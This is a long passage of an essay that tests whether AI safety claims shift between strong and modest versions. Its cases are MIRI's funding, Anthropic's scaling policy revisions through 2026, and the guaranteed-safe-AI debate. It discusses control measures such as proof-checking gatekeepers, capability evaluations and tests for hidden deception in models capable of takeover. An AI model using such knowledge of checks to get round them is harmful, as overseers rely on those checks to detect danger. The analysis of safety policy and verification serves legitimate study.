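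One reason did depend on the strong claim. Open Philanthropy thought its own assessment might be wrong, and that supporting the research could be very valuable if it had more potential than it seemed to. This reasoning is sensible for a funder that wants to do the most good on average. A 5% chance of a benefit worth 1,000 is worth 50, while a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 is worth only 9. A funder can therefore think a strong claim is probably false and still value it more than a modest one it is almost sure of. The danger is that researchers can easily promise a larger benefit, so the funder has to lower the probability as the promise grows.

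The grants later got bigger. Open Philanthropy (2017) recalled its earlier reservations but recommended $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had turned down. In 2019 it recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years. The increases alone don't show that it had come to believe in agent foundations, because so much of the original case rested on other things.

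MIRI had openly described the field's understanding as very primitive, so it is not an example of a group caught exaggerating. The review is useful because it shows how much work it takes to examine an agenda's claims properly, even for a funder with expert advisers and a cooperative applicant. Few grants could justify that effort. The review was also a single decision, made when very few people worked on these risks full-time, so it isn't evidence of how carefully funders read alignment proposals now that there are many more.

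### Whether funders prefer easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has nearly the opposite worry. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that the field rewards people for working on easy problems. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. If she had stayed, her funders might have noticed that she had produced nothing and stopped paying. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps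 his funding. Funders can easily see that he has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether it will help humanity survive. After many rounds of this, most of the people left resemble Bob.

Wentworth tells a similar story about AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build AGI hears from two safety experts, one who thinks alignment is incompatible with racing and one whose views might just about permit it. He adopts the second expert's views as company policy, in a version even friendlier to racing. In this story, the claim that gets selected is the one most convenient for the person paying.

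Wentworth says he takes it as given that the field mostly works on the wrong problems, and that the selection argument would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones. He also thinks that people flinch away from hard problems and then rationalize. His examples of rationalization include a researcher who says she isn't trying to solve the full problem but hopes that an easier version will bring useful progress. That is a respectable modest claim, and it might be true. If every defence of easy work counts as a rationalization, no researcher can answer the charge. Kaj Sotala noticed the same difficulty in accusations of motte-and-bailey.

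The selection argument is more persuasive than the psychological one, partly because Open Philanthropy's review contains an example of the pressure Wentworth describes. The review listed a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of agent foundations among the things that might justify renewing MIRI's grant after two years. The request was fair, but an agenda is more likely to meet it if its value is easy to evaluate. Open Philanthropy also countered this pressure by funding MIRI partly because such unusual work would struggle to find money elsewhere.

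Wentworth's claim is about which work survives. Funding could still reward ambitious promises, because researchers choose their promises separately from their work. Bob can run easy experiments on debate and write in his renewal application that debate will keep superintelligence honest. The experiments give the funder something tangible to approve, and the promise gives it a reason to care. If a critic attacks the promise, Bob, unlike Alice, can fall back on real results. A funder that wants both visible progress and a large possible benefit may end up selecting for this combination, even if it believes only a fraction of what Bob says.

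## Scaling policies from 2023 to 2026

A scaling policy is an AI developer's published statement of the conditions under which it would add safeguards or stop developing more capable models. It is a safety plan rather than a research agenda, since a company can adopt one without proposing a new way to align a model. Scaling policies are still a good test case because critics applied the term "motte-and-bailey" to them specifically in 2023, and Anthropic, which published the first one, has since rewritten it. Readers can compare what the critics feared with what happened.

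A company that makes a strong claim in its scaling policy mostly gains people's patience rather than grant money. If people believe the company will stop before its models become dangerous, they have less reason to campaign for a law requiring it to, and worried researchers have less reason to refuse a job there.

### What the 2023 texts promised

The evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, developed the idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an RSP as a document in which a developer states how capable an AI system it can safely handle with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improved. A good RSP would specify which test results would indicate that further scaling was unsafe and which safeguards the developer needed. It would also explain how the developer would run the tests, whether it was prepared to pause, and how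 outsiders could check that it kept its commitments.

METR wanted responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. A conditional promise can appeal to both groups without being strategically vague, but only if the company specifies the condition. For example, a company might promise to stop development if a model passes a particular test. People who disagree about whether the model will pass will expect different outcomes, even though they understand the promise in the same way.

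Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

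Anthropic's central pledge was to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. During training, it would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin.

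Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 in 2023 because it thought any definition it wrote then would probably not last. It committed instead to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. When it announced the policy, Anthropic promised slightly more, saying it would write the ASL-4 *measures* before reaching ASL-3. Evaluations test whether a model has become dangerous, and measures are what the company does if it has, so someone who read only the announcement would have expected a fuller plan.

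Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, made the boldest case for the general idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has in mind some condition that would end it, and should campaign to get that condition into RSPs. He then described how RSPs could prevent an existential catastrophe. Companies would adopt them voluntarily, and governments would turn them into law. By the time models might be capable of taking over, researchers would know how to test whether people understood a model well enough to rule out hidden deception. A company that couldn't pass the test would have to stop scaling until it could.

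Hubinger called this one story of success and said he did not expect it to happen by default. He also wanted RSPs to contain an "explicitly empty hole" where the safety tests for models capable of takeover would eventually go, because nobody yet knew how to design those tests.

### The charges against scaling policies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, saw "a bit of a Motte-and-Bailey" in the way people discussed responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He made this criticism in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue with another safety researcher. The only RSP in existence was Anthropic's, which he thought lacked teeth. People at ARC Evals had in mind an ideal RSP, which he agreed could be great. He objected that people conflated the two and credited Anthropic's policy with the merits of the ideal one.

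He also disliked the name "responsible scaling policy" because it suggests that a company can scale responsibly and will normally keep scaling, and he thought neither was established. He suggested "conditional pause commitments" instead. The other participant agreed that this term was better but objected that it left out the safeguards, and cared less about the name.

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Akash Wasil raised the related worry that policymakers would form too favourable an impression of RSPs. He thought a good policy would list specific tests, the scores at which the company would stop, and the safeguards it would then use. It would also include evidence that the tests would be ready in time and would work, and address the problem of rivals who refused to take part. In the published texts, he mostly found a promise to improve security and run tests that the company had not yet specified.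 For the most dangerous systems, he thought the plan amounted to asking people to trust Anthropic to work it out later.

Wasil's criticism was at most a charge of negligence, not deceit. He wrote that the main texts by ARC Evals, Anthropic and Hubinger painted too optimistic a picture, "perhaps unintentionally", and he accepted that several of the gaps were unavoidable at the time. Some people had told him that RSPs were a deliberate attempt to dilute the policy debate, but he said he was not yet convinced.

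Both critics were describing claims made by several people, so it matters who said what. This is closer to Shackel's version of the charge than to Alexander's. In October 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Logan Bartlett podcast that simply stopping, indefinitely or for a set period, was an extreme position that didn't make much sense to him. Hubinger was giving his own opinion, and wrote that he thought pause advocacy was great, so his title and Amodei's remark don't show that Anthropic was both for and against pausing.

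At least one advocate, Paul Christiano, distinguished ideal RSPs from existing ones. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that "sufficiently good" RSPs could dramatically reduce risk. He claimed only that preliminary ones like Anthropic's meaningfully reduced it, by making protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. He added that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Habryka's charge doesn't apply to Christiano. It is a fairer criticism of the wider discussion, which used "RSPs" for both the ideal and the existing policies. A legislator who had heard that "RSPs" could dramatically reduce risk might well have assumed that Anthropic's would.

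### What the defenders replied

Hubinger replied to Wasil that RSPs were the most effective way he knew of to implement a pause. He said he did not think that RSPs were all anyone needed, or that pauses were bad.

Another commenter called this a confused motte-and-bailey in its own right, because the most effective method someone knows of may still not work, while calling a method "an effective way" implies that it does. The commenter added that "done right" suggests everyone else is doing it wrong. Hubinger replied that his title plainly meant that RSPs were, as far as he knew, the right way to do pauses, and that he was defending exactly that claim.

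Whether the distinction matters depends on the reader's decision. A campaigner choosing between two proposals needs to know only which is better, but a minister deciding whether RSPs would be enough needs to know whether they work. Hubinger's clarification doesn't answer that question, but he had addressed it in his post, where he wrote that governments would have to step in and that the final tests didn't exist. The title mentioned neither point. In early 2025, a reviewer of the post made much the same criticism, saying that "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, but that a version with international regulation might be roughly right. Hubinger replied that he had made regulation the second step of his story. That was true, but the reviewer's complaint about the title was still reasonable, because many more people would see the title than would read the steps.

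A different commenter defended the policies by saying that writing better commitments was a hard open problem. The commenter would have welcomed specific tests for every dangerous ability and a method of handling races, but said nobody knew what these were. Wasil replied that he did not blame ARC Evals for failing to solve the problem. He thought that if nobody could write an adequate policy, the policies' proponents should have told governments so plainly and asked for the time and powers needed to do better. He also guessed that he could improve on Anthropic's commitments in a week or two with a few advisers, though he conceded that Anthropic might have found his versions too costly.

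Wasil has the stronger argument about communication, but it is less clear how confident the published descriptions were. Anthropic said in its policy that its evaluations were unlikely to be comprehensive and that it would be building the aeroplane while flying it.

METR edited its page on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that it would seem to recommend RSPs instead of regulation, or instead of an immediate global pause if one could be reliably achieved. The revised page says near the top that voluntary commitments will not be enough. METR recorded the date and reason for the edit in a footnote and linked to the original version.

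### Whether Anthropic filled in ASL-4

The participants in Habryka's dialogue called the missing section an IOU, because in 2023 Anthropic had asked for credit for something it would write later. Habryka's discussion partner estimated a chance of about 60% that Anthropic would publish ASL-4 evaluations and some reasonably specific ASL-4 safeguards within two years, provided that no model had triggered ASL-3 in that time. Habryka said he roughly agreed. He was bothered by the other 40%, in which the policy would have persuaded people to stop pressing Anthropic about building dangerous AI, and won it the support of leading figures in AI safety, even though the policy never became anything concrete.

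The proviso seems to have failed. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, but called this a precaution because it hadn't established that the model needed them. The estimate therefore can't be neatly scored as right or wrong.

The underlying promise can still be checked, and the result is mixed. The early-2025 reviewer noted that, about a year and a half after its first policy, Anthropic had not added ASL-4 requirements. In March 2025, Anthropic published version 2.1 of the policy, which introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into two. When someone later complained that ASL-4 was undefined, Hubinger replied that this was false because the policy included the thresholds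 under the names CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. He added that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it.

That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic never said what an ASL-4 model would be, but a weaker one on timing. Anthropic had promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations before training an ASL-3 model, and the new CBRN threshold appeared less than two months before Claude Opus 4 did. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its general promise to define each level's evaluations in advance, saying that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels. It followed through even less on the ASL-4 measures mentioned in its 2023 announcement. By 2026, it had concluded that listing specific controls for future levels was too rigid, and it stopped trying to.

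### The exception for races

Scaling policies had an escape clause from the beginning. In 2023, METR worried that careful developers might slow down while careless ones kept going. It suggested that a company could reserve the right to continue scaling if the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. A company that used this clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

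Anthropic's version was narrower. The company said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make the case public as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not obviously have qualified as such an emergency.

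A clause like this is hard to write well because few companies think of themselves as the careless one, so each can decide that the world would be worse off if it stopped. But Wasil thought Anthropic was right to include it. Because the clause was in the published policy, a critic can say that it weakened the pledge, though not that Anthropic invented it later as an excuse.

The pledge itself survived several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both open by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The details around it changed more:

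| Version | Date it took effect | Changes that bear on the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, and to define ASL-4 evaluations before training an ASL-3 model |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept the pledge; replaced the fixed sixfold margin with more general requirements; early signs of autonomous replication now led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards |
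| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added and split thresholds; dropped the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the general pledge with company plans, recommendations for the industry and promises that depend on competitors |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are sensible. For example, it said that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. Several of the changes also gave the company more discretion, which leaves outsiders fewer ways to show that it has broken a commitment.

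### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divided the company's earlier commitments into measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors and recommendations for what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The company wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, in which developers acting separately may produce a result that none of them wants. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its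 decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic did not give up pausing altogether. It promised to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- *Anthropic is well ahead*: if it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
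- *All its competitors are careful*: if every developer that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's promise to pause does not cover the situation in which a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards. A pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, so an unconditional promise would have meant the most there.

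In 2023, Anthropic rejected a closely related argument, explaining in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one too. It measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. Under version 3.0, the company can argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other systems unavoidably create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must both approve.

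The critical reading is that Anthropic enjoyed the benefits of the pledge for more than two years and withdrew it before it could become a serious burden. The collective action problem was already known in 2023. METR described it within a week of Anthropic's first policy, in which Anthropic had thanked METR for its advice. If the problem makes an unconditional pledge unwise, the pledge was also unwise in 2023, when people were praising Anthropic for making it.

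On a more sympathetic reading, the first policy was partly an attempt to get others to follow. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong RSP within months, and Hubinger hoped that governments would make such policies compulsory. If a company makes a promise hoping that others will follow and they don't, openly withdrawing it may be more honest than keeping a promise the company expects to break. A critic commenting on Hubinger's post had asked companies to publish one policy for acting alone and another for acting under an agreement, so that readers could see the difference, and Version 3.0 does much of that.

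The fairer reading depends on what Anthropic's leaders believed in 2023, which the published policies can't establish. If they expected to keep the pledge even when rivals did not follow, they later changed their minds. If they already doubted that they would, the narrow emergency clause misled people about how much the pledge depended on what other developers did.

In 2023, Habryka pointed out that a scaling policy could be either a forecast of what a company would do or a promise that bound it, and that a binding policy gave the company a reason to commit to very little. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moves closer to a forecast. Anthropic says that the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are public goals it will grade itself against, and that they are "not hard commitments". Habryka's dialogue partner, who had argued the optimistic side, later wrote that he wished he had said that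 AI companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally, and that the hope for voluntary policies was that they would build consensus and encourage work on safeguards. There would have been much less to argue about if proponents had said this in the 2023 announcements.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic did pause some of its training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it reported pausing for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and also halting external cybersecurity evaluations.

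The pause is evidence against the most cynical view of version 3.0, that a company which no longer promises to stop never will. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 pledge, which was to stop scaling for as long as the safeguards took, possibly years. Anthropic paused only part of its training, and for a limited time. A promise also matters when the company would prefer to break it. A firm with a security problem may want to stop for its own sake, so we can't infer from its pause how it would behave if a reckless rival were a month behind.

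### Which of the four conditions hold

A critic who applies the four conditions must first decide which two claims to compare. Anthropic's strong claim is that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Its modest claim is that it will publish its plans and risks, and will hold back if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are careful too. Hubinger's strong claim is that RSPs are an effective way to pause, and his modest claim is that they are the best way he knows of.

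| Condition | Anthropic | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted the strong claim | Met: pledged in 2023 and repeated in 2024 and 2025 | Disputed: the title is unqualified, but the post is not |
| Offered the modest claim as the original meaning | Not met: presented version 3.0 as a change | Disputed: said that this was the title's plain meaning, which a critic denied |
| The claims would justify different things | Met: a government has less reason to rely on a pledge that depends on competitors | Met for anyone deciding whether RSPs are enough |
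| Returned to the strong claim | Not met | Not met |

As the second row shows, Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that its previous policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. A company retreating to a motte would have denied making that pledge, so Anthropic's change was not such a retreat. Anthropic added that it had always meant the policy to be a living document, and it did say in 2023 that the policy would evolve. But it also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, so those who expected the thresholds and tests to evolve had little warning that the pledge would too.

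The 2023 charge against the wider discussion holds up better. METR's ideal and Anthropic's policy shared a name, people praised the idea for qualities the existing policy lacked, and defenders could answer criticism of the policy by pointing out it was only a first attempt. Leahy and Alfour also cited support for RSPs as the newest example in their complaint about concealed views. None of this shows that any one person switched between claims, and METR's dated correction is evidence that it didn't want to benefit from the confusion.

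People who relied on Anthropic's pledge may still have a different grievance. Someone who joined the company because it had promised to stop, or who argued against stricter laws on that basis, is entitled to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise they had acted on. The company's openness about the withdrawal does little to help them.

The fourth condition could still change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If Anthropic now told a legislature that it would always stop when its safeguards fell behind, and cited the summer's pauses as proof, it would be returning to the claim it gave up in February with no better defence than before.

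## Guaranteed safe AI: whether a narrower claim is a retreat or a clarification

Anthropic's strong and modest claims appeared more than two years apart, so readers could see one replace the other. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of alignment agendas that aim for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. It is a harder case because its proponents have made strong and modest claims in the same papers. If a critic attacks a strong claim and a proponent defends a modest one, the proponent can often show that she or a colleague had already published the modest claim.

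### Three claims in order of strength

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the strongest claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They imagined a world where no one deploys an AGI without a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without such proofs. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, and a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust search for the proof, then check the result themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro thought all this would soon be technically feasible.

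The subtitle of *Provably Safe Systems* calls the approach "the only path to controllable AGI". The abstract describes it as the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI, and the paper later describes it as probably the only way to avoid existential risk. The abstract's claim is close to a truism, because if a guarantee means a proof, only a proof can provide one. The claim about existential risk is much bolder, and would be false if people could survive by using some other method or by not building AGI at all.

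The argument for the bolder version starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. So if no proof of a system's safety exists, the axioms allow some situation in which the system does harm, and Tegmark and Omohundro think a powerful AI may well find it. But that situation might be impossible in reality, because the axioms may leave out a fact about the real machine. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that none exists.

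*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes a somewhat weaker claim. It gives the family of agendas its name and proposes the approach as a way to solve the AI safety problem in general, even for AI more intelligent than humans. It argues in the abstract that the approach is necessary, but later says that it "may not be the only route" to safety guarantees. Researchers might instead extract an understandable set of rules from a neural network and prove properties of those rules directly.

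The weakest claim is that proofs could make some bounded systems safer, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials or an AI chip that works only in an approved location. Both papers include this claim. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provable safety could bring large gains before anyone knew how to specify "Don't harm humans" formally. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that such partial successes might be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals were not. A proponent who defends the bounded claim today is therefore not inventing it under pressure, although it is much weaker than the claim that proofs could make AGI controllable.

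### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose that an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. A guarantee about it would need three components:

- *World model*: a mathematical description of how rain, rivers and gates change the water level.
- *Specification*: a precise statement of what is acceptable, such as a chance of flooding the valley of no more than one in a million per year.
- *Verifier*: a program that shows, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the AI's decisions meet the specification if the world model is right.

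The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier has to approve its decisions before they take effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
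| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | A bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which lets users know how much remains unchecked after a finite time. Its definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser and also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, as the computation continues indefinitely. A developer who stopped such a computation after a week might not know how much it had missed. Two systems could therefore both count as "guaranteed safe" while offering very different assurance, so a critic would learn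 more by asking a proponent for the three level numbers.

### Why a proof depends on its world model

Suppose the verifier proves that the reservoir AI has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood this year, if the world model is right. The engineers think there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, perhaps because a gate can jam in a way nobody expected. If it is wrong, they put the chance of a flood at 10%. With these invented figures, the overall risk is:

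0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.005

This is about 0.5%, or roughly 5,000 times the proved figure. If the proof had reduced the first term to zero, the total would still be 0.5%, but halving the chance of a model error would halve it. To bring the total down to about two in a million, the engineers would have to be 99.999% sure that the model was right in every way that mattered.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they suppose that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will then meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this minimum is about 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. This is a good reason to verify a system for a short period and then check it again before letting it continue.

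They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs. If the water stopped behaving as the model predicted, a simpler backup controller would take over. If this prevented four-fifths of the floods that would otherwise follow a model error, the 10% in the calculation would fall to 2% and the overall risk to about 0.1%. But the engineers would probably have to estimate that fraction from tests, and the agenda's proponents argue that tests alone are not good enough for dangerous systems.

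### What the critics attacked and what the proponents defended

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in an essay on an AI safety forum that formal verification was very unlikely to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, was also sceptical in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, who wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI with 16 others, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, speaking only for herself.

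Dickson's main objection was that proofs apply to models, not to the world. He pointed out that when engineers verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, they proved only that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, and nothing about the landing itself. Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model but replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof that covers everything such a model allows will hold in reality as long as reality stays within the model's limits.

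Dickson attacked the claim that people could have proofs about physical outcomes, while Ammann defended proofs relative to a cautious model. Dalrymple and colleagues had already included both parts of her version, the dependence on a model and the preference for cautious ones, in their definition. Her version is harder to find in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper. They compared the guarantees of verified hardware to "immutable laws of physics", but they also listed bounding the errors in physical models as an unsolved problem.

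A model can also be too cautious. A reservoir model that allowed for any amount of rain could never be wrong about the rain, but no controller would pass the test.

Dickson also wrote that most advocates believed in proofs that could effectively guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Ammann called this a false dichotomy between certainty and estimates, since one can also prove that a probability is at most 1%. Here too, the 2024 paper had already allowed for such bounds. But the absolute version does appear in the 2023 paper, where Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anyone who wants to be sure their AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should never run a version that doesn't provably obey those requirements. Ammann's reply is therefore a good defence of the 2024 paper but a weaker one of the 2023 paper.

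Ammann conceded more about the agenda's scope. Dickson doubted that chatbots would ever come with proofs that they won't misinform people. Ammann said the approach was not promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She said it was best suited to subjects that scientists understand well and that are not too chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also set an upper limit on the AI's capabilities. The agenda was for systems that might be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, but that could not discover and exploit new physics by computation alone.

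Dalrymple and colleagues had warned that "harmful" advice would be hard to define, but set no such upper limit. Their examples included household robots that ensure no harm comes to humans, and a "climate agent" that would stabilise the climate through geoengineering. Ammann's reply therefore narrowed the agenda, at least as she defends it. She was open about the limits, and her reply makes it much clearer where the approach is supposed to work.

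Omohundro answered Hatfield-Dodds separately, in a comment on Ammann's post. By his account, the talk made three objections:

- Large neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to verify.
- Reality is too complicated and too poorly understood.
- AI that people use only as a tool would be unstable and uncompetitive.

He largely accepted the first objection for today's language models, which was why he wanted "gatekeepers" that check the actions a system proposes rather than its internal workings. Tegmark and Omohundro had already written that even inscrutable AI systems could be required to supply proofs for their recommended actions, so this was not a retreat. He answered the second objection by saying that engineers in every field deal with a complicated world by designing things they can model.

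His answer to the third was much more ambitious. He said that an AI that accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. That is hard to reconcile with Ammann's view that nobody can formally specify safety for a chatbot. So two proponents answering the same critics defended claims of quite different strength.

Omohundro also repeated that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods, so he did not abandon the "only path" claim when challenged. But formal methods could be necessary and still not work. If Dickson is right that strong proofs are out of reach, and Omohundro is right that nothing else is good enough, nobody has a safe way to build AGI.

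### Four versions of the DNA example

The clearest dispute about what the proponents had originally claimed was over machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argued that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. A commenter objected that he was attacking a broader proposal than the one in the papers, and that he had been reasonable, if uncharitable, about Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims but had wrongly treated the 2024 proposal as essentially the same. The 2024 proposal described machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is a much narrower goal than predicting whether any new virus would be harmful.

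Omohundro made a similar complaint about Hatfield-Dodds's talk. He said he and his co-authors "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system for deciding which DNA sequences are safe. They assumed a whitelist of sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would show only that an AI couldn't get the machine to make anything else.

There are at least four versions of the proposal:

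| Version | What someone would have to show | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | The machine cannot make certain pathogens | Dalrymple and colleagues, in a list of easier tasks |
| Whitelist | The machine cannot make anything that experts have not approved | Omohundro's comment |
| Cell-entry test | A virus's proteins cannot get it into a human cell | Ammann's reply |
| General harm test | A sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit | Dalrymple and colleagues, in a worked example |

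The first two versions require proofs about a machine and a list, while the other two also require a model of biology. The commenter was only half right about Dickson. The 2024 paper contains both the blacklist and the general harm test, which is the one Dickson quoted. But he overstated what that test requires, because setting an upper limit on a risk can take much less information than predicting exactly what a virus will do.

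Omohundro's account fits the papers less well. He co-authored the 2024 paper, which includes a general harm test. In the 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro said that AI for biochemical design would refuse to produce anything that was not "provably safe for humans", and they did not mention a whitelist. A whitelist would be one way to meet their separate demand that synthesis machines have a proof of safety, but it doesn't account for their claim about design software.

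This reply comes closest to a retreat to the motte. Omohundro presented the modest version as what he and his co-authors had meant all along, but the two versions would justify different things, because a whitelist leaves the hard scientific question to the board. However, a critic would also need to show that he later went back to claiming an automatic test. He may have misremembered what he wrote more than a year earlier.

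Ammann defended a stronger version. She argued that scientists could guarantee that a virus won't infect people by modelling how each of its proteins interacts with those on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. She admitted that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that the larger defence system she wanted to build around it was beyond current capabilities. Her test covers less than the 2024 example, which included toxic substances as well as pathogens, but it is specific enough for a biologist to find a mistake in it.

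### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, backs this agenda with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was its original director. Ammann succeeded him and published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. According to the plan, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and by doing so to help build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

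The first big change came in late 2025. The programme had planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine-learning abilities its workflow needed, but Dalrymple stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of these abilities would probably arrive soon without ARIA's help. He also thought that, more likely than not, he would have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money into an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof.

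ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Ammann's revised plan adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

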